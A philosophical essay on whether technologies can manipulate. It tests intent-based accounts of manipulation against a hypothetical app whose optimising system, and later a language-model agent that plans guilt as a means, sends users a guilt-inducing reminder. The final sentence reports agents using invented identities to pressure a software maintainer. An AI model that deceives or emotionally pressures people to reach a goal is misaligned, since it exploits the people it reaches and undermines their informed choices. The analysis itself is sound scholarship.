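# Can technologies manipulate? Manipulation proper, looser senses of the word, and manipulation-like influence

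## What manipulation is and where technology raises a difficulty

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that most people find objectionable, though philosophers disagree about its exact definition. The word also has innocent uses, as when a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane, and philosophers of free will use it for the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by brainwashing or brain surgery. In everyday manipulation, which is milder, the target (the person being influenced) can still think and make choices, but the manipulator has influenced those choices in a way that seems improper.

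Suppose that Irving wants Tonya to do one thing and she plans to do another. He has run out of good reasons to offer her, and he is unwilling to force her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with this example and ten tactics that Irving might try. He might make Tonya feel guilty about her preference, charm her until she wants to please him, nag her, warn her that her friends will scorn her, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. In *Online manipulation*, the philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Michael Klenk (2022) mention flattering a new partner as a kind of manipulation that can seem harmless or even fun. If Tonya is planning something seriously wrong, making her feel guilty about it may be no more than fair moral criticism.

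Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, treat Shakespeare's *Othello* as a paradigm of manipulation between people. Iago wants Othello to believe, falsely, that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, so he plants her handkerchief among another man's belongings. Othello concludes that she has betrayed him and kills her.

Manipulation falls between rational persuasion and coercion, as a medical example shows. A doctor uses rational persuasion if he explains why a patient needs a drug and leaves the patient to weigh the explanation, and coercion if he makes a threat so severe that no reasonable person would resist it. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose 1986 book on informed consent contains one of the earliest sustained discussions of manipulation, described a doctor who makes it clear that a refusal will upset him. The patient, unconvinced but intimidated,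 takes the drug to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King counted such in-between cases as manipulation.

Not every influence that falls in between is manipulative, however. Dressing well for a job interview and showing someone a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs both influence people by something other than argument, yet few people would call either manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, gives a narrower definition, which it attributes to experts, of manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". This definition fits Iago, but it fits guilt trips less well, because their targets often know what is going on. It also requires that the influence serve a goal, and with software it may be hard to say whose goal that is.

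Most definitions fall into three families. One holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, for instance through an influence the target does not notice. Another treats it as trickery, which gets the target to adopt a false belief, an unfounded suspicion, excessive guilt or some other faulty state of mind. The third treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as sulking or nagging. Each fits some cases but not others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry observes, a nagged parent notices the nagging, and peer pressure need not involve any falsehood. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, while others doubt that any single definition will cover everything people call manipulation.

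These families mostly concern what happens to the target and how, but there is a separate dispute about the influencer's state of mind. The intent requirement is the claim that an influence is manipulation only if the influencer has a certain aim or motive, which need not be conscious. Many philosophers accept some version of it, for reasons that Marcia Baron has done much to explain. The requirement causes little trouble in stories about people, since Irving and Iago plainly have aims, but it becomes awkward when no person is in the manipulator's role.

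### Technology as a tool and technology as a manipulator

In many cases that people describe as manipulation by technology, the manipulator is someone using the technology as a tool. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that a modern Iago might plant suggestive messages on Desdemona's social media account, or tamper with what the couple say to each other through a voice assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminals already use AI-generated content to manipulate people into sending money or sensitive information.

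Someone who manipulates through technology may be far from the target. W. Jared Parmer (2022), in *Manipulative Design Through Gamification*, describes designers who build an artefact so that people who use it exactly as intended end up doing what the designer wants. Irving has to watch Tonya and adjust his tactics as he goes, whereas a designer can do the work once and leave. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) raises the related worry that cheap and plentiful personal data leaves people vulnerable to those who "build, control, and deploy" the systems that use it. Technology makes a large difference in such cases because it can make manipulation more effective and harder to detect, but somebody is still doing the manipulating.

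Some hold that technology can never be more than a tool for human manipulation. Sven Nyholm (2022), in *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, likens this position to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. The intent requirement also supports it. As Jongepier and Klenk point out, if manipulation takes intent and machines have none, then a machine seems to be at best an instrument, and a human must be doing the manipulating.

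The difficulty is that sometimes no human being fits the description. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by philosophers who work on the question, describes an imaginary case. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows American users of all political views extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, and gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified opponents keep watching and clicking. The engineer foresaw none of this and wanted only to match people with things they already liked. The horrified viewers, at least, seem to be victims of manipulation, but it is much less plausible that the engineer manipulated them. If anything did, it was the algorithm, in which case a technology has manipulated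 people in its own right.

The propaganda complicates this example, though. Those videos would alarm many viewers no matter what put them on the screen, and their makers presumably had aims of their own. A more ordinary example isolates the question of intent.

### The reminder case

Suppose an app sends a reminder to people who have stopped opening it, and a text generator has written two versions. Text A reads "You have two new messages", and text B reads "Your friends keep asking why you left them". The app sends each text to 1,000 users, and 100 return after text A and 160 after text B.

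An optimising system, which is software that tries variants and keeps those that score best on a set measure, selects which text to send next. Its developers have instructed it only to raise the number of lapsed users who return. Text A has a return rate of 10 per cent and text B has one of 16 per cent. If the two texts worked equally well, chance would produce so large a gap less than once in ten thousand such trials. The system therefore soon sends text B to nearly everyone. At these rates, text B would bring back 160,000 of a million lapsed users, compared with 100,000 for text A.

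Nobody in the example aimed to make people feel guilty. The developers wanted people to come back and never looked at the winning text. They asked the text generator for short reminders and did not mention feelings. The example assumes that the generator had no aims of its own, though whether a text generator could have them is a further question. The optimising system stores two labels and some counts, and it would have done the same arithmetic if the labels had stood for two shades of blue. The example stipulates that people came back because they felt guilty. The counts do not show this, because curiosity about the friends could have had the same effect.

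On its face, text B looks manipulative under any of the families of definitions. If no friends have asked, it gives the user a false belief. If one or two have, it still invites disproportionate guilt, since neglecting an app is not abandoning one's friends. It puts mild emotional pressure on the user to return. Unlike text A, it gives no information about what is waiting in the app. Nyholm's list of manipulative tactics, drawn from Baron's work, also includes playing on guilt.

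In a second version of the case, a marketing manager replaces the optimising system. She reads both texts, sees that text B will make people feel guilty, and picks it for that reason. The same people receive the same text, and the same 160 in every thousand return. Most people would readily call what she did manipulation. The two versions differ only in how text B was chosen.

One possible reply is that a reminder has to say something, and any wording will sway its readers one way or another. Defenders of nudges, the small changes of presentation that steer people towards better choices, have used a similar argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry counters it with the example of a crowded subway train, where some bumping is inevitable but a passenger is still not excused for deliberately shoving a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The analogy counts against the manager,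 who chose guilt on purpose. Its implication for the optimising system is less clear. Nobody deliberately chose the wording in that case, but it was no accident either, because the system found out which wordings worked and repeated them.

### Five answers

The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises the same problem for an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and other platform features and keeps whatever increases a chosen behaviour. It lists five possible answers, which apply to the reminder case as follows.

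1. Manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind. The optimising system can then manipulate users just as the manager does.
2. Manipulation requires intent, and so the reminder case contains no manipulation. If the users have a grievance, it needs another name.
3. Manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, or can exert "manipulation-like" influence.
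4. Manipulation consists in a lack of concern for how one's influence works, which is roughly Klenk's view. The system manipulates to the extent that its operation shows no such concern, and a system that counts only returns shows none.
5. The system is manipulative because its designers took too little care to keep it from treating users manipulatively. They need not have wanted anyone to feel guilty. It is enough that they never checked.

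The entry plausibly predicts that many people will find the first two answers unappealing. If manipulation doesn't require intent, something else has to distinguish it from the many accidental influences that have similar effects. If it does require intent, and nothing more can be said about such cases, then a user who complains about text B is mistaken, even though she has correctly described what the text did to her.

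The last two answers both depend on carelessness, but the fourth attributes it to the system and the fifth to the developers. Suppose the developers had screened every text with reasonable care and text B had still slipped through. The fifth answer would no longer apply, because the developers would not have been careless. The fourth might still apply, since the system would be as indifferent as before to how its messages worked.

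This report tests the third answer, which holds that manipulation proper, or manipulation in the strict sense, requires intent, and that technologies can manipulate only in a looser sense of the word or exert a "manipulation-like" influence. A user who says that an app manipulates her is using the word loosely, like a driver who says that his car refuses to start. "Manipulation-like" describes the influence itself, and implies that there is a real kind of influence that resembles manipulation in important respects but lacks its intent. The encyclopedia entry credits the looser sense to the philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues and "manipulation-like" to Nyholm, although the Cardiff University post makes clear that Pepp's group favours a definition without intent.

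The advantage of the third answer is that the user can still complain about text B while the manager and the optimising system stay in separate categories. But that separation depends on how much intent manipulation requires. A strict requirement may exclude people whom everyone regards as manipulators, but some machines may meet one that is weak enough.

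## The intent that manipulation is said to require

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish general and specific versions of the claim that manipulation requires intent. In the general version, a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. A specific version adds that the manipulator must intend something in particular, such as misleading the target.

The general requirement excludes the weather but hardly anything that people do. The Cardiff University post describes a passer-by who triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, yet the passer-by has not manipulated him. The passer-by can form intentions but had none concerning Daniel. To explain this case, anyone who holds that manipulation requires intent has to say at least that a manipulator is trying to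 influence somebody.

Many definitions go further. Among those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jason Hanna's refers to the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo's requires the manipulator to interfere with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. The exact wording matters for the reminder case because the developers certainly wanted lapsed users to come back but didn't think about guilt.

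### An intention to lead astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, the philosopher Noggle (1996) developed one of the most influential specific requirements. He pictures a manipulator as adjusting levers inside another person for belief, desire and emotion, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. For Noggle, to act manipulatively is to try to lead someone astray by moving a lever away from its ideal setting.

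In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food. Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks, playing on her sympathy so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. Gretel already knows what he wants, and he isn't trying to change her beliefs.

People often disagree about what is true, relevant or appropriate, so Noggle judged manipulation by the influencer's own standards. Lying works the same way, since someone who asserts what she believes to be false is lying even if it is true. He also argued that prohibiting manipulation makes little sense if people cannot tell when they are doing it. An influencer may not know what is really appropriate for the other person, but she knows what she takes to be appropriate and whether she is steering the other person away from it.

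On this account, no technique is manipulative in itself. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is using moral persuasion. Noggle contrasts this with Jack, whose partner Jill is afraid of losing her job. Jack reminds her of the danger while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, because he hopes anxiety will make her give in. Both speakers use facts to influence someone's feelings, but only Jack is trying to make something irrelevant seem important.

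The same rule implies that some unattractive characters are not manipulators. A racist who stirs up fears he thinks are warranted does not act manipulatively, although Noggle says he might be doing something worse. When the philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion sincerely, Noggle replied that such a person, if any exists, is not a manipulator. Nor would the marketing manager in the reminder case be one if she honestly believed that people who neglect an app have deserted their friends and ought to feel bad about it, even though her users would get the same text and feel the same guilt. Noggle could call her self-righteous instead, but it seems odd that her users would have to find out what she believes about friendship before they could complain of manipulation.

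Noggle's requirement also seems to exclude some insincere people from counting as manipulators. Jongepier and Klenk discuss Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment. She doesn't care about the environment and only wants to win office. She appears to be manipulating the voters, yet she isn't trying to give them a bad belief or an unsuitable emotion.

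### Baron's combination of aim and recklessness

Baron sets a weaker requirement for intent in her 2014 chapter, "The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation". Mens rea is the legal term for the guilty state of mind that a crime requires. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she describes a manipulator's state of mind as "the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants", combined with recklessness about how to achieve it.

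That aim is very ordinary. The manipulator need not want to deceive anyone, damage anyone's reasoning or do any harm. Her fault is that she pursues the aim with too little concern for the other person as an agent, someone who makes up their own mind based on reasons. Baron adds that a manipulator may be unaware of having the intention.

Suppose a father wants his adult daughter to come home for the holidays. On the phone he mentions his bad heart, the empty house and her mother's last Christmas, and he keeps returning to whichever subject makes her hesitate. He has never thought about how guilty she ought to feel, so he isn't trying to make her feel guiltier than she should, and he may not meet Noggle's requirement. He does meet Baron's, because he has a definite aim and doesn't care how his remarks produce their effect as long as she comes.

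Baron's concern with the manipulator's outlook goes back to her 2003 paper "Manipulativeness", which treats that trait as an Aristotelian vice of excess. Manipulative people try too hard to influence others, or do it in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. People with the opposite vice never offer advice that might help, or let a drunken guest drive home. A good person falls somewhere between the two. This explains why the aim in Baron's later account is innocent, since wanting to influence people is not wrong and a good friend sometimes has to do it.

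Writers on this subject often repeat Baron's example of an imaginary apology. Someone says she is sorry for having manipulated another person, then adds that she didn't mean to, didn't realise she was doing it, and would never have acted as she did had she known. Jongepier and Klenk report Baron's explanation that the apology sounds strange because it implies that manipulation can be unintentional. A comparison with other apologies supports her. People often say they are sorry for hurting someone and didn't mean to, but it would be much stranger to apologise for lying and claim not to have meant to lie. In this respect, manipulating someone seems more like lying to them than like hurting them.

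But the apology makes several denials, and some are odder than others. Baron allows that manipulators can be unaware of their intentions, so "I didn't realise" cannot be all that makes it odd. After a quarrel, the father might well say that he had been manipulating his daughter without realising it. He could not sensibly add that he had never wanted anything from her. The example therefore supports the claim that manipulation requires an aim of some kind, but it does not show that the aim must be conscious or must be to lead the target astray. The apology also comes from a person, who could have meant to do what she did, so its strangeness is poor evidence about cases in which there is nobody to apologise.

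### Joan's gifts

In a 2014 chapter, Kate Manne considered whether a manipulator's aim must be conscious. Her character Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Manne tells the story so that it seems plausible both that Joan's giving is a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that she does not consciously intend this. Manne later goes further and says that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

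If Manne is right about Joan, a manipulator can sincerely deny having any manipulative intention. A philosopher who thinks manipulation must be conscious can reply that Joan is merely being awkwardly generous. But her relatives feel guilty whenever a parcel arrives, and it would be strange if they were wrong to call this manipulation just because Joan does not know herself very well.

The example still depends on intent, because it works only if readers credit Joan with an aim that she has not noticed. Manne seems to have thought so too. Her 2012 workshop paper, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, assumes that manipulative behaviour is intentional and calls the assumption fairly innocuous, on the understanding that people can act intentionally without deliberating and without seeing clearly what they are doing.

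The same paper discusses the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly tries to make other people happy. She sets up a love affair and persuades a widow that her husband, who had abandoned her, wanted to come back before he died. Manne finds this manipulative, although Amélie means well and mostly seems to do her targets good. So even if manipulation requires some aim, that aim need not be selfish or hostile.

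When the aim can be unconscious, an observer has to infer it from what the person does. If Joan gave gifts only to relatives who had stopped telephoning, gave larger ones after each missed birthday and stopped when the visits resumed, that would be good evidence that she gave them to be noticed. The optimising system's messages follow a somewhat similar pattern, since it sends more of whatever brings people back. An observer can, however, explain Joan's pattern by a wish for attention and a sense of injury that she has hidden from herself. Whether software could have anything comparable is a further question, but that question is harder to dismiss if the requirement is loose enough to include Joan.

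### What intent is supposed to explain

Philosophers have three main reasons for keeping intent in the definition of manipulation: it excludes accidents, it fits the way people blame manipulators, and it might explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

Daniel's story gives a reason to exclude accidental effects from manipulation. A song in a shop may make someone weep, and a colleague's new haircut may make someone envious. If every such effect were manipulation, the word would lose most of its use as a criticism. Requiring an aim to influence the target is enough to exclude these cases, so this reason does not support a stronger requirement such as Noggle's. It may not establish even the weaker one. The Cardiff University post expresses optimism that a definition without intent can be revised to exclude Daniel's case. If it can, defenders of intent will need another argument. Text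 B is not an accident of this kind, since the optimising system kept sending it because it worked.

A more promising argument for requiring intent starts from blame. Jongepier and Klenk observe that manipulation may always be a reason for blame or praise, which many people think apply only to those who can form intentions. Experiments on a related question also suggest that intentions matter to ordinary moral judgement. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw studied cases in which someone does wrong under a constraint that a third party has created, and found that the third party's intentions alter moral judgements by changing how people reason about causes.

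Still, people also blame one another for carelessness. A driver who kills a cyclist while reading a message is to blame, even though he did not intend to hit anyone. Blame requires somebody who could have acted better, which supports the general requirement and perhaps Baron's recklessness, but it does not require an intention to lead anyone astray.

Noggle admits that his requirement makes it difficult to blame people for manipulation. Suppose that Smith has made Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith manipulated him, an observer would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected his words to have. Observers can seldom learn this much about a stranger. Noggle concludes that manipulation is poorly suited to blame and punishment, and that it would be better to teach people to examine their own intentions. This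 may be good advice between friends, but it is less help to somebody who wants to complain about a company whose intentions she cannot examine.

The remaining reason for requiring intent is that it could explain what different forms of manipulation have in common. A planted handkerchief and a long sulk affect their targets in very different ways, and it is not obvious why both should be called manipulation. The common element may be in the manipulator rather than the target. For Noggle, it is the intention to lead astray, which Iago and Hansel share. Baron's vice of excess offers another way to connect the two cases, since trickery and pressure are both ways of going too far in influencing others.

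Both proposals have trouble with particular cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, coercion is also an excess of influence. So is the behaviour of someone who keeps offering rational arguments about another person's private decision after being asked to stop, though that person is hardly a manipulator. Noggle's version leaves out pressure that people apply in good faith, as when a teenager nags for a phone that she believes her parents owe her. Jongepier and Klenk make the more general point that coercion presumably requires whatever intent manipulation requires. Intent may therefore be part of what makes something manipulation, but it will not distinguish manipulation from related kinds of influence.

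Trickery and pressure may have a common effect on the target after all. According to Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025), manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or emotions, while pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. Critics have questioned whether pressure works this way, since a parent who buys the telephone to get some peace may have sensibly judged that peace was worth the price. If the account can deal with such cases, it will unite trickery and pressure by their effect on the target.

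### Children and habitual manipulators

Children often seem manipulative before they are capable of very complicated intentions. A three-year-old who cries louder when her grandmother comes into the room wants a biscuit. She probably doesn't also have a view about how much sympathy is appropriate and intend to make her grandmother exceed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry allows that childhood may reduce the blame a person deserves, but calls it counterintuitive to say that children cannot act manipulatively at all.

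Noggle says something close to this. He argues that many sulking children have an inflated sense of their own importance and really believe they are entitled to the attention they demand. He thinks calling such a child manipulative makes no more sense than calling someone a liar for saying something false that she believes. He may be right about some sulks, but his reply is less convincing about the three-year-old, who probably has no opinion about what she is entitled to and has just learnt that crying works.

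Baron's account handles this case better, although much depends on what recklessness means. The child aims to get what she wants. If recklessness means ignoring something that she could have taken into account, a very young child may not be capable of it. If it only requires showing too little concern for her grandmother as someone who makes her own decisions, nearly every three-year-old is reckless. But stones and optimising systems also lack concern for people. On Baron's account, a stone is not a manipulator because it isn't trying to get anyone to do anything, so the account still relies mostly on the aim.

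Habitual manipulators raise a different problem. The encyclopedia entry cites Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who describes the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders as frequent, consistent and an integral part of how they deal with other people. If such behaviour is largely automatic, it may involve little intention. But habits can serve aims. An experienced driver who changes gear without thinking still does it to slow down. Bowers suggests that manipulation in prison can be a low-key way of fighting back against a system that has taken away a person's freedom, which is also an aim. Habitual manipulators are therefore much less of a problem for Baron than for anyone who thinks manipulation requires conscious planning.

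### Intention as one feature among several

The arguments so far assume that intent is either part of the definition or not. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, rejects this assumption, arguing that all attempts to define manipulation have failed and that the word expresses a cluster concept. Such a concept has a set of criteria, but no single criterion is necessary, and different combinations can be enough for it to apply.

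Cohen's cluster centres on the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, several features affect how apt this metaphor is. One is an intention to influence someone in that mechanical way. Others are that the influence gets into the target's head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent, has effects she does not want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation without a sharp boundary.

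An intention to manipulate is not sufficient on this view. A salesman might set out to manipulate a customer and then find that accurate information persuades her to buy. The intention is also not necessary, which matters more for the reminder case. Text B affects users psychologically and exploits their readiness to feel guilty about friends. Users cannot see that the app chose the wording for its return rate, and few of them would want a notification to make them feel guilty. Only the intention is clearly missing. The manager's message has the same features plus the intention, so it is a clearer case of manipulation, but the difference is one of degree.

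If Cohen is right, the third answer is wrong to make intent the boundary of manipulation proper. A defender could reply that intention matters more than the other features on the list, because the metaphor of operating a mechanism suggests an operator and fits less well without one. This seems a fair objection to treating the features as a simple checklist, but it does not show that an operator is strictly necessary.

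Cohen's cluster also includes many harmless things. For him, calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly is manipulation, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Someone who accepts his whole view may readily agree that text B is manipulative, but will still need a separate argument that the users have reason to complain.

### Technology as only a manipulator's tool

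Writers on digital influence often keep the requirement of intent and look for that intent in the people behind the technology. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. They describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone covertly by exploiting weaknesses in her decision-making. If someone uses the technology for this purpose, the intent can be attributed to that person.

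The technology is then only an instrument, but Jongepier and Klenk add that its role may still change how much blame or what legal response the manipulator deserves. Its role does not determine whether manipulation occurred. This view fits the marketing manager's case perfectly. It also makes it harder for a company to blame its software for what its staff set out to do.

When the optimising system makes the choice, the developers are the obvious people to consider. They can form intentions, and they had the aim Baron describes, since they wanted lapsed users to come back. They did not meet Noggle's requirement, because they did not intend to make anyone feel too guilty. Whether they were reckless depends on what they knew, since recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking a risk. Developers who knew that such systems often settle on emotional appeals, and who sent the winning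 text without reading it, would be reckless in that sense. If the possibility had never occurred to them, they would at most be negligent, and it is less clear that Baron's account covers negligence.

Even if the developers were reckless, their state of mind cannot be the whole explanation. If text A had won the trial, they would have had the same aim and been just as careless, but users would have received a plain notice of two new messages, which hardly anybody would call manipulation. A plausible version of the tool view therefore requires both a fault in the developers and a certain kind of influence on the users. We cannot identify that kind of influence from the developers' intentions, so a full account of manipulation has to describe it separately.

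Jongepier and Klenk allow that a manipulator can be a group, so the missing intent might belong to the company as a whole, which can pursue a policy that no single employee chose. But if the policy is to raise the number of returning users, the company wants what the developers wanted, which did not include making users feel guilty. If users complain about text B and the company keeps sending it, somebody now knows how the message works and uses it anyway, which is much closer to what the manager did. The tool view handles this later stage well but has trouble with the messages sent before anyone knew.

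Part of the trouble is that the tool view starts with the person who does the influencing. Noggle explicitly takes acting manipulatively, rather than being manipulated, as the basic notion. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's edited volume, instead asks what has to be true of somebody who has been manipulated. It argues that technology can manipulate people in this sense whether or not it has intentions of its own.

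The difference between the two starting points is clearest if text B got past developers who had carefully screened every text and so were neither reckless nor negligent. A user who opens the app because text B made her feel that she had deserted her friends has had the same experience as a user whom the manager targeted. Someone who regards technology as only a tool must conclude that the first user was not manipulated, because there was no manipulator. The only way to avoid that conclusion while keeping the intent requirement is to find an aim in the optimising system itself.

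## Whether machines can have that intent

A looser sense of "manipulate" is necessary only for systems that lack the intent manipulation proper requires. If some software can have an aim the way Joan does, it may be a manipulator in the strict sense. Whether it can depends partly on what it is to have an aim, which philosophers were already debating in the 1970s and 1980s, using chess computers and thermostats as examples.

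### Real and as-if intentions

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett considered how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. She could take what he called the physical stance and trace the signals through its circuits, but there are far too many of them. She could take the design stance and work through the program, but the best chess computers of the day were already too complicated for even their designers to do this. Her best hope is to treat the computer as a rational opponent and ask which move would best serve its goals, given the information it has. Dennett called this the intentional stance. "Intentional" is a technical term here that covers beliefs, desires and other states that are about something, as well as intentions.

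In that paper Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. The player will make the same predictions whether she speaks of its beliefs or its stored information, and she can drop the stance when it stops being useful. A decade later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, he held, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagined Martian physicists who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that he was ordering shares, because many other movements would have placed the same order.

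This seems to count too many things as believers. Dennett admitted that one could describe the lectern in his lecture room as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that it would, so the description doesn't improve our predictions, and he thought this counted against treating the lectern as a believer.

John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), made a sharper distinction by comparing three sentences. If a man who has drunk nothing all day says he is thirsty, he reports a real mental state, which has what Searle called intrinsic intentionality. If he says his lawn is thirsty, he is speaking figuratively, because the lawn only behaves as if it wanted to drink. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" does mean that the speaker is very thirsty, but it gets its meaning from the people who use it,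 so Searle called its intentionality derived.

Searle held that as-if intentionality is not a weaker kind of intentionality. A thermostat that "perceives" a change in temperature has no mental states, and the metaphor is harmless unless someone takes it literally. He added that anyone who rejects the distinction between as-if and real intentionality must say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth, since it behaves as if it did. Dennett could reply that the stone is like the lectern, because the law of falling bodies already predicts where it will go.

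The two philosophers also disagree about consciousness, so that reply does not settle the matter. Searle thought that other mental notions can be fully understood only through their relation to consciousness. He could accept Joan's unnoticed aim, since he allowed that very few of a person's mental states are conscious at any moment, but he would not attribute an aim to software that has no conscious life. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, called Searle's view of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic".

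The optimising system in the reminder case has little claim to a mind on either view. Anyone who knows the program can predict its choice by comparing two return rates, even though it is natural to say that the system wants users back and thinks text B works better. Dennett's discussion of the thermostat also suggests how little such a system could believe. A thermostat may have a state that corresponds to the boiler being on, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected differently. Dennett argued that its states would be about heat, and about this particular room, only if it had many more ways of learning about the room and acting on it. Similarly, the optimising system could choose between two shoe advertisements without any change to its program, so even if it has a goal, it has no beliefs about friends or guilt.

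Text B is still an accusation that people are deserting their friends, even if nobody meant it as one, because its words have the derived intentionality of any English sentence.

### A definition of intention for artificial agents

Computer scientists have tried to define intention in a way that observers can apply to software without first settling whether it has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth. In the paper's first version of the definition, an agent who does *a* intends to cause an outcome *o* if some alternative *a′* would be just as good for the agent, provided that *a′* was guaranteed to cause *o*.

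The definition separates what an agent intends from side effects it only foresees. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. He does intend to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway.

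Ward and colleagues refine this for agents who have several reasons at once and for outcomes that depend partly on chance. In the full definition, π is the agent's policy, meaning the rule by which it acts, and π̂ is another policy that it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes O in a particular situation if O belongs to a set Y, possibly a larger one, for which

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

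Here E is the expected value, and Y is fixed only in certain situations, which must include the one in question. No smaller set of outcomes or situations may satisfy the inequality. This condition excludes side effects and outcomes the agent would have got anyway.

Suppose the optimising system's utility is one point for each returning user. Text B earns it an average of 0.16 points per message, and text A earns 0.10. If everyone who would return after text B were certain to return after text A too, text A would also earn 0.16, and the system would have no reason to prefer text B. By this definition, it intends some of the return visits. If the 100 people in every thousand who return after text A would also return after text B, the system intends only the other 60 returns, because its choice of text makes no difference to those 100 people.

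Whether the system intends the guilt is less straightforward. Ward and colleagues count the means to an intended result as intended too, so a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. In the reminder case, text B brings people back by making them feel guilty. If text A was sure to make them feel just as guilty, it would presumably bring back at least as many people, which suggests the system intends the guilt as a means.

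However, the definition applies to the world as the agent represents it. The paper borrows a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know they were the same man. The optimising system has no representation of guilt, only two labels and some counts, so it intends the return visits but not the guilt.

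Because it is hard to examine how an AI system represents the world, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition of intent. An observer makes sure that an outcome will happen whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. If it does, it intended the outcome. They apply this test to earlier experiments with software agents trained to play the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin, although its designers had wanted it to. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, did change course, so it had intended to get the coin.

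Suppose every lapsed user gets a reproachful phone call from a friend and feels as guilty as text B would have made them feel. Text A now works as well as text B, so the system stops favouring text B once it has new counts. It would have done the same if the gap between the texts had closed for any other reason, so the change doesn't show that the system had been aiming at guilt, even though an observer looking for guilt would conclude that it had.

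Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree when an agent acts optimally however its environment changes, and switches policies only for a better one. They also warn that the observer's causal model has to match the agent's. The behavioural test is therefore misleading here if the observer's model includes guilt and the system's does not.

The system's aim of getting return visits meets the first half of Baron's requirement, at least if having an aim takes no more than this definition demands. It does not meet Noggle's requirement, because the system has no view of how guilty anyone ought to feel. Neither this aim nor the developers' own distinguishes text B from text A. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, a recommender system that can keep people watching by showing them either the comedy or drama they prefer or something addictive. It aims at watch time in both cases.

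### Agents that plan in words

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next, often after writing out a plan. Suppose the developers in the reminder case replace the optimising system with such an agent and give it the same instruction. The agent writes that people who have stopped using the app probably feel bad about neglecting their friends, and that a message saying their friends have noticed should bring them back. It then writes text B. Nobody told it to use guilt, but its written plan now includes guilt as a means of getting return visits.

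The plan is not conclusive, since the agent might have produced text B without it. The developers could test this by telling the agent that the users already feel guilty. If it then dropped the reproach and sent a plain notice, that would be some evidence that it had intended to make them feel guilty. It is very tempting to attribute an aim in real cases too. In August 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had used invented identities to pressure a human software maintainer.

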